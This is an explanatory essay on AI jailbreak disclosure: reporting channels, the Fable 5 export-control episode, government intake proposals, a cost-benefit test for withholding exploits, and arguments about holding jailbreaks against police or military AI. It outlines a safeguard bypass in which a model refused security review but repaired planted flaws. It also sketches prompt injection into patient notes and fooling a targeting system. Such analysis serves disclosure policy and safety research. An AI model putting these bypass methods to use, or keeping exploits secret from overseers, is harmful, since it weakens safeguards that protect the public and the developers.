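Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately if they want all of them to know, because the organisations that receive reports don't pass them on by default. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and organisations that collect AI incidents. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers the team consulted didn't know these channels existed, which the team considers one reason why so many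 jailbreaks end up on social media.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI. A reporter first classifies the problem, which determines the further questions the tool shows. Only six fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the report without sending it to anyone, or have the tool send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once. The tool accepts anonymous reports.

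FLARE-AI, unlike a developer's own channel, accepts reports about any AI system, so the researcher could in principle name the police application as well as the model. But she might struggle to fill in the details of the report. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it to fix a flaw, because the same model runs inside many products. She knows both for the public chatbot but not for the police system.

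FLARE-AI also can't make anyone act on a report. Its reports feed into the process run by the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed software vulnerabilities between finders and vendors since 1988, but AI developers still choose whether to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse with more authority. It would accept jailbreak reports all year round and verify submitters' identities. It would grade each report on a public scale, with outside specialists checking dangerous answers, then notify every affected developer and give them a limited time to fix the problem. After that deadline, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

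Such a body would help with several of the problems Barton-Cooper faced at xAI, because a developer could no longer suppress a report or assess its own failure. But the clearinghouse would notify "relevant government entities" at the same time as the developers. That is sensible when the danger is a terrorist using a chatbot. In the researcher's case, however, one branch of government runs the system, and the proposal gives her no say over which agencies are told about her finding.

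### How Amazon's finding took Fable 5 offline

The best-documented case of a jailbreak report reaching a government involved Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on June 9, after American and British government testers examined it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the US government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

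Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

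Other accounts make this look less accidental. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

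Officials had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and believed they had "proof". Senior officials met on Friday morning, and several calls with Anthropic followed. At 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive. It required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model.

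The department was using its power over exports. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and this applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Anthropic's engineers travelled to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Public access to Fable 5 began to return on July 1. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models,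 and report malicious activity to the government.

### The hours before the directive

A senior White House official told Politico that the directive was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". In this account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to about half a dozen senior officials over three calls. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and repair it with the government's help. He asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, a White House adviser, went further and wrote publicly that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

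A person close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it did not explain. Another of Axios' sources denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company had reviewed a research report but could only assume that the directive was based on it.

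Parts of both accounts can be true. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and that he was on the phone within an hour and a quarter. The directive arrived about four hours after that, which left time for a 90-minute deadline to pass and for officials to keep pressing him. Both sides agree that he defended the safeguards and argued that a narrow bypass was less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. They disagree about whether officials offered to work with the company before threatening it, and about how much officials told the company. Most of these details come from anonymous people with a stake in the dispute, so outsiders can't settle either point.

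### How serious the finding was

Anthropic showed the Amazon research to Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who now runs Luta Security. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked to. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

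Moussouris concluded that this did not bypass the safeguards. People who defend computer systems need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she thought that removing this ability would make the model worse for them. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). They argued that several other models could do much the same work.

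The finding still had some value for attackers. Kahn notes that a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws in other people's code. But every other model that Anthropic tried could write the same attack demonstration as Fable 5, which would put the capability gain at or near zero on the company's scale. However, Anthropic drafted that scale after the dispute and centred it on the comparison with other models that it had used to defend itself.

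Moussouris says Anthropic does not pay her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026), so she had no financial interest in her verdict. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the research. Her prediction about a repair was half right. Anthropic's new classifier does block the technique, but it also hinders defenders, as she had warned.

### What telling a government can set off

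The Fable 5 case provides some support for going to a government, which can force a developer to pay attention, something hardly any private reporter can do. Amazon's finding led a cabinet secretary to phone the developer within about a day, and a repair followed within three weeks. Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a far more dangerous jailbreak and got an automated reply.

But the reporter doesn't get to choose what the government does with that power. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, but the directive applied only to Anthropic's. It's unclear whether he expected such a directive. The shutdown also affected people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it was shut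 down.

Officials had other reasons to act against Anthropic, so it is unclear how much the jailbreak contributed. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also threatened such controls a couple of weeks earlier, after it learned that a foreign company with suspected Chinese ties had access to Mythos. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the motive. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

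Someone who reports a jailbreak to officials may therefore be giving them a justification for something they already wanted to do. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the powers it relied on for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic complied anyway. In October 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was still arguing that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

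The case is a less useful guide to the researcher's own choice, because the US government was worried about what members of the public could do with Fable 5 and wanted stronger safeguards. Her city's police use the model, and they may prefer weaker safeguards or want her method. The NSA examined Amazon's finding, but the published accounts deal with its use as evidence against Anthropic, so it's unclear from them whether an agency would keep a jailbreak it found useful. She also lacks Jassy's access, and an official who has never heard of her might not answer her email, just as xAI didn't answer Barton-Cooper's.

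In the settlement, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It also agreed to join the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. So a researcher who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should assume that US agencies may learn of it. China's reporting rule for software flaws has a similar effect, though it is mandatory for companies there.

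Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the episode could make AI companies less open with the government. If he is right, companies may also become less willing to solicit jailbreak reports, because any report could become the basis for another directive.

### A permanent intake process

CNAS blamed much of the trouble on improvisation. Four days before the controls ended, it proposed that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, set up a permanent process for jailbreak incidents.

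1. The two agencies receive a new report and reproduce the attack, along with variations on it.
2. They try it on models from other developers.
3. They assess how severe it is.
4. They share the information with other parts of the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk.
5. The government matches its response to the severity. It might ask for a simple repair or broader changes to the safeguards, restrict the model to users with verified identities, or in the worst case cut off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their own defences.

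The severity assessment has four axes. Three closely resemble Anthropic's and measure how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting answers are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, which CNAS calls depth, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out by itself. CNAS also proposes that the agencies meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

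In June, the second step alone could have changed the outcome. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, and CAISI could have checked that claim before the Commerce Department acted, rather than during the shutdown. But the process might not have prevented the directive if officials mainly wanted it for other reasons.

The proposal is less suitable for jailbreaks of systems that the government uses. Reports would go first to the NSA, which collects intelligence, and then to other agencies, some of which may run the jailbroken model. The proposal doesn't bar these agencies from using the jailbreak, and it has no default of disclosure like the VEP's. The government would also decide what the public may learn. These are ordinary precautions for a hacking tool, but a researcher who wants to expose a weakness in a police system would be asking permission from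 the government whose police use it.

### Publishing to put pressure on a developer

If a developer ignores a private report, the finder can try to pressure it by publishing the jailbreak. Customers and journalists can then ask why the jailbreak still works, and the developer can no longer hope that nobody else will find it. The threat of publication has a similar effect, so coordinated disclosure normally sets a date after which the finder may publish. Without that date, a developer that prefers not to act can delay without consequence.

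Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a recent case from software security in which an independent researcher stopped cooperating and publicly disclosed six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. They describe it as a warning of what happens when vendors make excessive legal threats or go back on promises made in good faith. They write that finders may publish to force a quick repair, but also to get attention or to retaliate. The case is good evidence that mistreated researchers do publish, but weaker evidence that publishing gets better results than persisting with the vendor would have.

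Anthropic's open cyber programme is the closest thing to evidence that outside pressure works on an AI developer. The company introduced it after the shutdown made its handling of jailbreaks international news. But most of that pressure came from the government, and nobody had needed to publish a dangerous working jailbreak.

Publishing a jailbreak is most harmful before the developer has repaired it. Attackers usually still need some hours to turn a published software flaw into an exploit, but they can use a published jailbreak prompt immediately. Anthropic took 19 days to repair the narrow Fable 5 jailbreak and start bringing the model back into service. If someone had published a universal jailbreak for weapons questions instead, Anthropic would have had to choose between immediately blocking a large share of legitimate requests and leaving the jailbreak usable while it trained a better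 classifier. A jailbreak might never be repaired on a copy of the model that the developer can't update.

The finder can reduce this risk by announcing that the jailbreak exists, naming the model, showing redacted replies and giving the date she told the developer, without revealing the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave did roughly this in the xAI case, when they described the report and the company's silence ten months later but not the jailbreak. Readers then have to trust the finder, and a company can reply that the problem is minor, as Anthropic did about Amazon's finding. The finder can respond by letting an independent expert reproduce the jailbreak privately.

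Even a limited announcement of a jailbreak helps attackers a little, because they learn that it is worth searching for. A researcher who has joined a bounty programme with an agreement like OpenAI's or Anthropic's has probably given up the right to make such an announcement.

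## Who is harmed by disclosure and who by secrecy

Fixing a jailbreak in a model that the police use may protect the public from criminals, but it may also remove a weakness that protected residents from the police. Whether a researcher should report the jailbreak therefore depends on who would gain or lose from the fix, and by how much.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing knowledge helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against it. The paper followed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Both sides of the debate over that decision borrowed from software security. OpenAI called its delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure".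 Critics replied that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that others could build it without OpenAI's release.

Publication adds little for attackers who would have found the knowledge themselves or heard of it from other attackers, or for those who can't understand it or lack the resources to apply it. The attackers who gain most can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a finished tool extends the zone to people with hardly any skill.

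Defenders gain if they didn't already know of the problem and if publication leads more people to work on it. There must also be an effective solution and an easy way to get it to everyone exposed.

By these criteria, the case for disclosing software flaws is strong, because patches are usually quick, complete and easy to distribute. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaws themselves, so publication helps them less. The case for disclosing flaws in locks is weak. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

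Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. Norms that work for software might therefore be wrong for AI.

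The framework was designed for research papers and models, and a jailbreak falls somewhere between those and a software flaw. The developer can often fix a jailbreak centrally, though not completely, and a published prompt is ready to use. A private report gives the developer the same information without giving it to unskilled attackers, so the framework favours private reporting over publication even more strongly for jailbreaks than for software.

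The framework also excludes a common excuse for publishing, that some other researcher will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. By that standard, someone who finds a jailbreak can't justify posting it by pointing to similar prompts that appear on social media every week.

All of this depends on who counts as the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about misuses such as face recognition aimed at vulnerable groups. If the police system is such a misuse, the residents are the defenders and the jailbreak may be one of their defences. Reporting the jailbreak to the developer then informs the attacker's supplier. Publishing it doesn't help the residents for long either, because a public method of hiding posts also shows the police what to look for.

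### The people affected

The researcher's choice affects at least six groups.

| Group | She reports it and the developer fixes it | She publishes it before a fix | She withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users of the model | Stricter filters block some of their harmless requests | Emergency filters block more, or the developer shuts the model off | Nothing changes for them |
| Victims of criminals who use the jailbreak | Criminals lose one method | Any criminal can copy the method at once | They remain exposed if a criminal finds the same method |
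| Subjects | They lose any protection the jailbreak gave them | They can use it until the police or the developer react | They benefit only if someone uses it on their behalf |
| Operator | Its system becomes harder to fool | Outsiders can interfere with the system, and staff can evade its refusals | It relies on a system with a flaw it doesn't know about |
| Developer | It pays for a repair but avoids a scandal | It has to repair the model in a hurry and in public | It has no chance to repair the model |
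| Holder | She may earn a bounty, often in return for silence | She may take the blame for what others do with it | She has to guard the secret |

These groups overlap. A resident whose posts the police read with an AI model may use the same model at work and also be the victim of a fraud written with the help of a jailbroken model. Not everyone whose posts the police read deserves protection from them. A method that hides a protester's post could also hide a post by someone planning to attack the protest.

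Someone who holds a jailbreak also faces risks herself, which may bias her decision about whether to disclose it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, so a researcher may stay silent because she fears the consequences for herself. Her silence has the same effect on everyone else as a principled decision to withhold.

### A simple test

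Suppose the researcher is choosing between a private report and keeping the jailbreak among a few people she trusts. Withholding beats private disclosure only if

B > f × r × H + q × L

where

- B is the protection the subjects lose if the developer closes the hole,
- f is the chance that a report leads to a fix,
- r is the chance that a hostile party finds the jailbreak,
- H is the harm that would result,
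- q is the chance that the holder leaks it, and
- L is the harm a leak would do.

The right-hand side is the harm that reporting prevents. H is multiplied by f and r because a report stops a hostile finder only if such a finder exists and the developer acts. The second term accounts for storage, since a holder who reports can delete her copy, while one who withholds has to keep it safe, which the NSA failed to do with EternalBlue. B, H and L are in the same arbitrary units. Every number below is illustrative because nobody has measured any of these quantities.

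Suppose the police and the general public use the same model, with f = 0.6, r = 0.5, H = 100, q = 0.05 and L = 100. The threshold is then (0.6 × 0.5 × 100) + (0.05 × 100) = 30 + 5 = 35. The subjects' protection would have to be worth more than a third of the harm a criminal could do with the jailbreak.

Criminals have less reason to search for an exploit in a system that only does surveillance, and could do little with one except hide their own posts. With r = 0.2 and H = L = 5, and the other values unchanged, the threshold is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, which even modest protection would exceed.

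Most of the gap comes from H and L. If r stayed at 0.5 in the surveillance case, the threshold would still be only 1.75. The researcher therefore needs to know what else her exploit unlocks. A trick that only changes the risk label on a post falls under the surveillance-only case. Her wording gets answers to nearly any forbidden request, so it falls under the shared-model case, even if she cares only about the police.

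An H of 100 may also be much too low for a shared model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention former members of Boko Haram who said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. If a jailbreak could help with such an attack, H might be 10,000 on the same scale. The first term would then be 60, even with only a 1 per cent chance of a terrorist finding the jailbreak.

### What an unresponsive developer changes

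Some developers ignore reports, as xAI appears to have done with Barton-Cooper's. If f falls to 0.1 for the shared model, the threshold falls from 35 to 10, because a report stops few criminals if nobody acts on it. This seems to be a good argument for withholding when the developer is unresponsive.

But the formula assumes that reporting costs the subjects all of B, even if the developer does nothing. This can happen. The developer might warn the police, who then start checking posts by hand, or the researcher might have signed an agreement that forbids her to tell the subjects about the method. If neither applies, an ignored report leaves the subjects' protection intact, and they lose B only with probability f. The condition is then f × B > f × r × H + q × L. Dividing by f gives

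B > r × H + q × L / f

and a low f now raises the threshold.

| Chance of a fix (f) | Threshold if reporting always ends the protection | Threshold if only a fix ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

When only a fix would end the subjects' protection, reporting the jailbreak to an unresponsive developer does them very little harm, and it lets the researcher get rid of a secret she might leak. So a developer's silence is a reason to withhold only if the report itself would hurt the subjects. She can partly control whether it does by refusing confidentiality terms and leaving the police out of her report.

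### What the test leaves out

H should include only the harm that a fix would prevent. Where universal jailbreaks are plentiful, r is close to 1, but a criminal who loses one can build another. Suppose r is 0.9 and nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway, so that H and L are both 10. With f back at 0.6, the threshold is 5.9. But B also shrinks, because the subjects could switch to another jailbreak too.

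The researcher knows much less about B than about H, because she has seen her wording work on the public model but has never tried it on the police system. If success there would be worth 100 to the subjects and the chance of success is only one in five, the expected value is 20, below the threshold of 35. A holder who sympathises with the subjects may easily overestimate that chance, since she won't see any evidence that corrects her estimate.

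B is also zero if nobody uses the jailbreak. She has to share it to protect anyone, and sharing raises q. If she gives it to 50 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The threshold for the shared model then rises from 35 to about 70.

Adding up harms and benefits also leaves out rights. A resident may have a right not to have the police score her lawful posts, even if the scoring does more good than harm overall. The victims of a criminal who uses the jailbreak have rights too, and a large benefit to protesters doesn't obviously justify exposing strangers to a weapon.

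Withholding exposes strangers to a risk they never agreed to bear for the protesters' sake, while a report would help repair a surveillance system the protesters never agreed to. Whether resistance to an unjust system can justify imposing such risks is a separate moral question. The test is most useful for rejecting weak cases for withholding. If B falls short even with generous guesses, the holder can't defend withholding by its consequences and would need another argument.

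### When refusals restrain the state

So far B has been positive because we assumed that the jailbreak helps people against the operator. But a jailbreak can also help the operator against them. For example, if a model refuses to pick out government critics from a set of posts, an officer can use a jailbreak to get the list anyway. Fixing the vulnerability then makes the subjects safer, so B is negative. Since the right-hand side can't be negative, withholding always fails the test in such cases.

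Some developers want their models to restrain the powerful in this way. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company tries to train into Claude. In a passage that Belshaw discusses on his blog, it asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists AI systems that follow illegal instructions as one means of carrying out a coup. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that systems designed to obey the law could make such abuses harder, much as corporate officers' duty to obey the law does.

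Models do refuse blatantly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test of eight models with 322 prompts requesting help that would violate the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts. But the prompts were not disguised, and the paper calls the refusals fragile. Someone with a jailbreak would get a much lower refusal rate.

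A model that refused only illegal requests would still help with much surveillance. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them automatically into a picture of anyone's life. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) also described how broadly the government collects data in a brief supporting Anthropic's court case.

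### What the Pentagon dispute reveals about refusals

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence of how much a model's refusals restrain a state customer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block anything based on the score, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

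The two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. The model might not have refused an official who wanted to break them, and he would then have had no need for a jailbreak.

Another agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), did run into refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. An agency on good terms with its supplier can ask for fewer refusals. A jailbreak is more useful to an official whom the developer wouldn't help, such as an officer who looks up a former partner or a minister who plans something illegal. Publishing a jailbreak does the most damage in those cases,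 because it gives such people something they couldn't openly request.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop them. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without restrictions. Hegseth added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label.

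The Pentagon used two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

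The appeals ruling could affect trained refusals as well as contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch off a deployed model. The judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. On that reading, a developer that trained a military model to refuse certain orders might also risk exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at restrictions a supplier enforces openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice.

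If other developers respond by giving governments more compliant models, fewer officials will need a jailbreak, and fixing one will protect fewer people. But model refusals still restrain some officials. The CyberWire cited an Axios report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite the Pentagon's label, and many agencies use commercial products that still have their refusals in place.

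The policy institute AFPI, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeal, argues that a company shouldn't keep a private veto over lawful military operations and that officials who answer to the public should define the terms of war. This objection is strong when an elected government has openly authorised an operation and a company's staff disagree with it. It is much weaker against refusals of illegal requests, because those refusals keep officials within rules that elected lawmakers made.

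A single jailbreak can both help and harm a system's subjects. The researcher's wording might hide a resident's post from the police model, but it might also get an analyst past the model's refusals. If the first effect would benefit the subjects by 20 and the second would harm them by 50, B is −30. Sharing the wording only with residents might avoid the harm, but a leak to the police would hurt the people she meant to protect. Police staff would probably benefit more from the wording than residents, since they can type directly into the system.

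### When a failure could hurt bystanders

Some state systems can injure people outside the dispute between operator and subjects. In the Pentagon case, Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. Hegseth, on the other side, feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, a concern the appeals court's majority took seriously. A model can do harm by acting wrongly or by stopping, and an exploit might cause either.

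Suppose someone finds a way to paint a lorry so that a targeting system no longer recognises it as military. The driver is safer if the system ignores the lorry, but the system might instead move on to the next best match and fire on a bus. The finder can't tell which will happen, because she can't test the weapon. Similarly, in a hospital system that ranks patients by urgency, text planted in one patient's notes could move her up the queue and push someone sicker down, even if she only wanted to correct an unfair score.

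The formula has no term for harm caused by using an exploit successfully, so the holder should subtract that harm from B. Suppose an exploit protects its users by 20 units, but using it carries a 10 per cent chance of a failure that does 300 units of harm to bystanders. The expected harm is 30, so B is 20 − 30 = −10, and withholding fails the test however low the risk of rediscovery or a leak. Exploiting a surveillance system that only sorts posts rarely causes such harm, though it could if officers send an armed team based on a label.

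Reporting a flaw in a weapon can also do harm. The repair protects bystanders but makes the weapon more reliable against its intended targets, who may include people the state has no right to attack. A finder who worries about this could announce that the system is easy to fool without revealing how. That might persuade the operator to keep a person in charge of each decision, or legislators to require it.

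For bystanders, the operator's response matters more than the developer's. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, but they use prompts that resemble real tasks, so they can easily miss an unusual input that someone has searched for. Until the Pentagon installs a replacement, only the military can add a human check or take the system out of service, and it won't know to do so unless someone tells it.

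## Whether civil-society groups may hold exploits against state AI

The researcher can do little with her jailbreak on her own, but a digital-rights group could try it on other systems, store it with similar ones and pass it to people the police are watching. The group would then be building a stock of exploits and choosing who benefits from them, which goes further than staying quiet about one flaw.

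Most writers on resistance to AI surveillance defend something more modest than holding exploits. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) covers altering or withholding one's own data, auditing systems and campaigning for bans. *Resistance in the data-driven society* (Milan, 2024) describes six tactics, with examples ranging from encrypted messaging to swapping loyalty cards to muddle a supermarket's records. A protester who wears printed glasses to confuse a camera is using a published method on her own face. Defending her doesn't settle whether a group may keep a stock of jailbreaks secret from the developer, or whether it may hold jailbreaks that might also work on systems unrelated to its cause.

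Keeping a flaw from the developer also departs from what researchers usually expect of each other. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) proposes that authors tell the vendor or a coordinating body about a vulnerability as soon as they find it. Authors could wait only if they gave clear and convincing ethical reasons, and a conference could reject their paper if it found those reasons weak.

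### Why securing a system can be a political choice

A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert and colleagues conclude that making such a system harder to fool also makes protesting near a camera harder. The same work can stop outsiders from finding out whose photographs a company used for training. When the US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2019 that it wanted machine learning "incapable of being deceived", Albert and colleagues pointed out that the agency hadn't specified who would be doing the deceiving.

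They therefore want vendors to refuse to strengthen a system against people whose rights are at risk, such as protesters facing an authoritarian government's cameras. They also want vendors to turn away customers with poor human-rights records and build in logs of how customers use the system. They model these proposals on the campaign to reform the spyware industry, though they admit that campaign has shown how little voluntary rules do against systematic abuse.

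This advice suits a vendor that builds a system for one police force. It is much harder to follow when the police use the same hosted model as everyone else, because the developer can't easily fix a jailbreak for its other customers and leave it open for protesters. The advice is also addressed to vendors, not to outsiders who find flaws. Someone might infer that if a vendor shouldn't strengthen a system, an outsider shouldn't give the vendor the means to do so, but Albert and colleagues don't go that far.

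Bruce Schneier, one of the four authors, had earlier favoured disclosing almost every software flaw. The two positions are compatible because fixing a flaw in a browser protects its users, while fixing one in a police camera can harm the people it films.

Few specialists in attacks on machine learning seem to think this way. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined the social-impact statements in 88 papers on such attacks and defences from a leading 2020 conference. Sixty-two papers treated resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Thirty-eight presented attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and 42 gave no clear sign either way. The conference had only just begun to require these statements, and 58 of them mostly repeated the paper's conclusions, so they may reflect writing habits as much as convictions. Still,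 a person trained in this field would probably report a flaw in a police system without asking whom the repair would help.

In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues want the field to build tools for citizens, such as phone software that disguises faces or the patterns in someone's internet traffic. They argue that states already have so much more data and computing power that even a slight improvement can matter to an individual activist. They also warn that such tools make individuals responsible for a problem that institutions should solve, that they may help disadvantaged people least, and that platforms could ban them as malware.

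Barez and colleagues also want stronger privacy protection and provable explanations of what a model relies on. They respond to two objections to these proposals. The first is that explanations can leak private data or be gamed, and they reply that researchers should develop explanations with statistical guarantees. The second is that people will run their own models at home, and they reply that most deployed systems are still centralised. Their answers on law and arms races are more relevant to secret exploits.

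### Scoring a secret jailbreak

*Technologies of Resistance to AI* (Agnew, McKee and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for judging whether a tool helps people resist an AI system: whose consent the tool needs, who has the knowledge and resources to use it, how quickly it works and how its risks compare with the harm it resists. The table gives the paper's scores for adversarial attacks in general and applies the same criteria to a jailbreak that a group keeps secret.

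| Criterion | Adversarial attacks, as Agnew and colleagues score them | A secret jailbreak held by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Only the harmed person needs to agree | The police and the developer have no say, but the group does |
| Accessibility | The harmed group often lacks the expertise | Subjects can't use it until the group shares it, though using it may then take little skill |
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate if the subjects can get text into the system, otherwise useless to them |
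| Safety | Less risk than the harm it resists | Low risk if it only disguises a post, very high if it also unlocks help with weapons |

Much depends on who can use the exploit. Agnew and colleagues favour attacks that work only for people whose data the system processes, because these give power to those people and few others. Text that someone hides in her own post is an example, whereas any customer can use a jailbreak typed into a public chatbot. Agnew and colleagues write that exploits open to anyone with enough technical skill, such as flaws in machine-learning software, are much less suitable for resistance because they empower a small group that is already powerful.

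That is close to an argument against stockpiling, although both untrained subjects and criminals could use a finished jailbreak prompt more easily than most software exploits.

### Hiding from a system

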